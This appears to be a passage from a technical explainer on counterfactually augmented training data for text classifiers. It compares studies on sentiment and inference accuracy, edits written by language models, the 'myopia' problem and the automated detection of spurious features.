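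Kaushik and colleagues compared 1,700 original reviews plus their edited versions with 3,400 original reviews. The OOD (out-of-distribution) column gives the average accuracy on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews.

| Classifier | Training reviews | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (support vector machine) | All original | 85.1% | 72.6% |
| Linear (support vector machine) | Half edited | 83.7% | 77.1% |
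| Recurrent network | All original | 80.4% | 66.4% |
| Recurrent network | Half edited | 81.5% | 79.2% |
| BERT | All original | 90.2% | 81.5% |
| BERT | Half edited | 88.5% | 85.8% |

BERT gained 4.3 points on unfamiliar text and lost 1.7 on familiar text, as expected if a classifier stops using clues that work only in the training domain. The control is unusually strict because it replaces the edited reviews with real ones instead of plain copies. But the comparison uses equal numbers of reviews without accounting for their cost. Each edit took about five minutes, which at the $15 an hour assumed earlier costs $1.25, as much as ten ordinary labels.

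### Evidence that the editors leave alone

Natural language inference gave worse results. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on 1,700 original sentence pairs plus their edited versions, 8,300 pairs in all. On MNLI, which covers other genres, this model did better than one trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than one trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. Minimal edits also add little new language, and the edited set contained about 42,500 different four-word sequences, against 60,200 in the ordinary set.

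A lack of variety in the edits can do more damage than a lack of new words. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the example of a woman whose two children are eating a pizza. The statement "The two children near the lady are eating something" is true, and a worker can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking". Because "two" appears in both versions, the classifier learns to ignore the number and may miss the error if a later statement says "three children".

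To test this, Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on edits of a single kind. A model trained only on edits that inserted words reached 79.3% accuracy on test examples with inserted words, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples. On test examples where the edit added or removed a negation, the model trained on insertions reached only 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for the other. When they held the number of examples constant, training on more kinds of edit raised accuracy on MNLI.

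They also found that edited data beat ordinary data on MNLI only with fewer than about 2,000 training examples, and that the benefit depended on the model. BERT scored slightly higher with edited data than with ordinary data (60.2% versus 59.7%), but RoBERTa scored lower (70.0% versus 73.8%). The edits also strengthened one spurious feature, because negation words appeared with the label "contradiction" more often in the edited pairs than in the originals. On MNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, training on the edits lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7%.

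Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call this problem myopia and describe it with a linear model. Let e be the strength of the real evidence that editors change, u the strength of the real evidence that they leave alone, and r the strength of the spurious features. The ideal classifier uses the first two. Ordinary training uses all three, and training on the edits uses only e. The cosine similarity to the ideal classifier is then

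ordinary training: 1 / √(1 + r²/(e² + u²))

training on edits: 1 / √(1 + u²/e²)

Suppose r is 2. If the editors change most of the evidence, with e = 3 and u = 1, the similarity is 0.85 for ordinary training and 0.95 for training on edits. If they change little of it, with e = 1 and u = 3, ordinary training stays at 0.85 but training on edits falls to 0.32. This fits the experiments, since a few opinion words usually determine the sentiment of a review, whereas almost any word can determine whether one sentence follows from another. Fan and colleagues admit that the model is idealised, since it treats the features as independent.

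Even in sentiment classification, some of the evidence is outside the words that editors usually change. One film review reads, "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". RoBERTa trained on original reviews correctly classified it as positive. After training on edited reviews, it classified the sentence as negative, apparently because it gave too much weight to "predictable" and too little to "but".

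### Two extra penalties

Fan and colleagues' fix adds two penalties to the training loss. The first treats the original and edited texts as separate environments and favours a classifier that works as well as possible in both. This restores the classifier's use of evidence that is useful in the originals but the editors did not change. The second compares the vectors of each original and its edited version, and makes the parts that do not affect the prediction more similar.

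The penalties raised average out-of-distribution accuracy by 1.0 to 5.9 points over training on the same edited data without them. The largest gain was for RoBERTa trained with program-edited reviews, from 81.6% to 87.5%. But RoBERTa trained on the unedited reviews alone reached 90.3%, so the penalties recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost by adding the automatic edits. With human-edited reviews, the penalties raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%, which is 2.7 points higher than without augmentation.

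The smaller gains are uncertain. For BERT with human edits, both versions of the study report 90.1% with the penalties, but they report different results without them. The earlier version, *Improving the Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), gives 89.0%, so the penalties add 1.1 points. The extended version gives 88.4%, so they add 1.7.

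### Counterfactuals written by language models

Language models make label-changing edits much cheaper and can make larger ones. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a model rewrite film reviews more freely to reverse their sentiment. In some settings, these rewrites worked better as training data than human edits, on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data.

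Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SALAD*, had an OpenAI model make minimal edits and compared these with human edits and with EDA, the simple word edits described earlier. They trained a large RoBERTa on about 1,700 examples per task. The table shows out-of-distribution accuracy, averaged over four datasets for sentiment and two for inference.

| Texts added | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
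| None | 85.6% | 73.6% |
| EDA | 90.4% | 71.0% |
| Human edits | 88.9% | 71.6% |
| Language model edits | 89.6% | 68.8% |
| Language model edits with contrastive training (SALAD) | 92.2% | 74.5% |

On sentiment, the language model's edits helped about as much as human edits, and EDA helped slightly more than either. Part of the gain from all three may come from longer training, since there was no control trained on repeated copies of the original reviews. On inference, both the language model's edits and the human edits lowered accuracy, as expected from the myopia argument.

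The full SALAD method did best on both tasks. Besides adding the edits to the training data, it makes a copy of each original with some unimportant words blanked out. Training then pulls the original's vector towards the copy's and pushes it away from the vector of the edited version with the opposite label. In this comparison, that training step mattered more than who wrote the edits.

Language models may also make unnecessary changes. One reviewer called a film "Long, boring, blasphemous" and was glad to see the ending credits. The human editor kept "Long" but changed "boring" to "fascinating" and "glad" to "sad". The language model also changed "Long" to "Short" and "ending" to "beginning". If it often did this, a classifier trained on the edits would learn to associate "short" with positive reviews.

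Recent studies often test classifiers on counterfactuals written by people. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that training on language model edits generally improved accuracy on such texts across several languages on the SIB200 task. *iFlip* (2026), which refines the edits through repeated feedback, evaluates classifiers on the original test set and on human-written counterfactuals. Accuracy on human-written counterfactuals probably overstates robustness to other changes. When Bae and colleagues used SALAD to train a sexism classifier, accuracy rose from 49.2% to 88.5% on human-edited texts, but only from 81.0% to 83.4% on a separate dataset.

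### What the builder must know and record

To rewrite a misleading feature as Feder and colleagues do, a builder has to know what the feature is, have a record of it for each text, and be able to change it without making the label wrong. When a city moves from letters to a messaging line, staff can see that the register will change, and the complaints system probably already records how each complaint arrived. Changing the register while keeping the label correct is harder, because capitals and exclamation marks may be real signs of urgency. The restaurant experiment has the same weakness. If a review says only "The food was cold", a version that leaves out the food has nothing to justify the label.

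A program can help to find misleading features that nobody has named. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use a language model to propose patterns such as "contains the word *never*", each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. The procedure then works as follows:

1. Check on one part of the labelled data whether the pattern goes with a label, and repeat the check on another part.
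2. Test whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
3. Have a language model remove the pattern from some texts without changing their meaning, and measure how far the classifier's prediction moves.

In MNLI, the odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present. The third step tests whether the classifier relies on such a link. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns the procedure selected, and RoBERTa on six. Ravuru and Srivastava then rebalanced the training data using the confirmed patterns, which raised accuracy by up to 12.6 points on HANS, the set of template sentences that targets word overlap. In sentiment classification, they found no pattern the classifier relied on, and rebalancing did not help.

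This reduces the need to know the feature in advance, but the search used 5,000 labelled examples, far more than most people who use augmentation have. It also finds only patterns that a line of code can detect. Someone still has to judge whether a pattern will stop being useful in the new setting. In wildlife photographs, for example, the number of trees stops being useful while the habitat remains so.

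Matching is also difficult when there are few labelled examples. Suppose a city has 200 labelled complaints, spread evenly over five labels and four districts, in 20 groups of ten. If 10% of complaints are text messages, each group contains one message on average, but about 35% of the groups will contain none (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so the program has no matched message to imitate for about a third of the letters. MIMIC-III contains over 2 million notes, together with medications and test results, whereas many text datasets contain only texts and their labels.

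None of these studies measured how often a small project meets all the conditions. A project seems most likely to meet them when the feature is broad and a computer already records it, such as the channel, the country or the website. An individual writer's style is harder, because separating style from subject takes many texts by each writer. For register, the city could show a language model unlabelled messages as examples, which would avoid the shortage of labels. But without matched examples, only a person who reads the rewrites would notice if the model had copied signs of danger along with the casual spelling.
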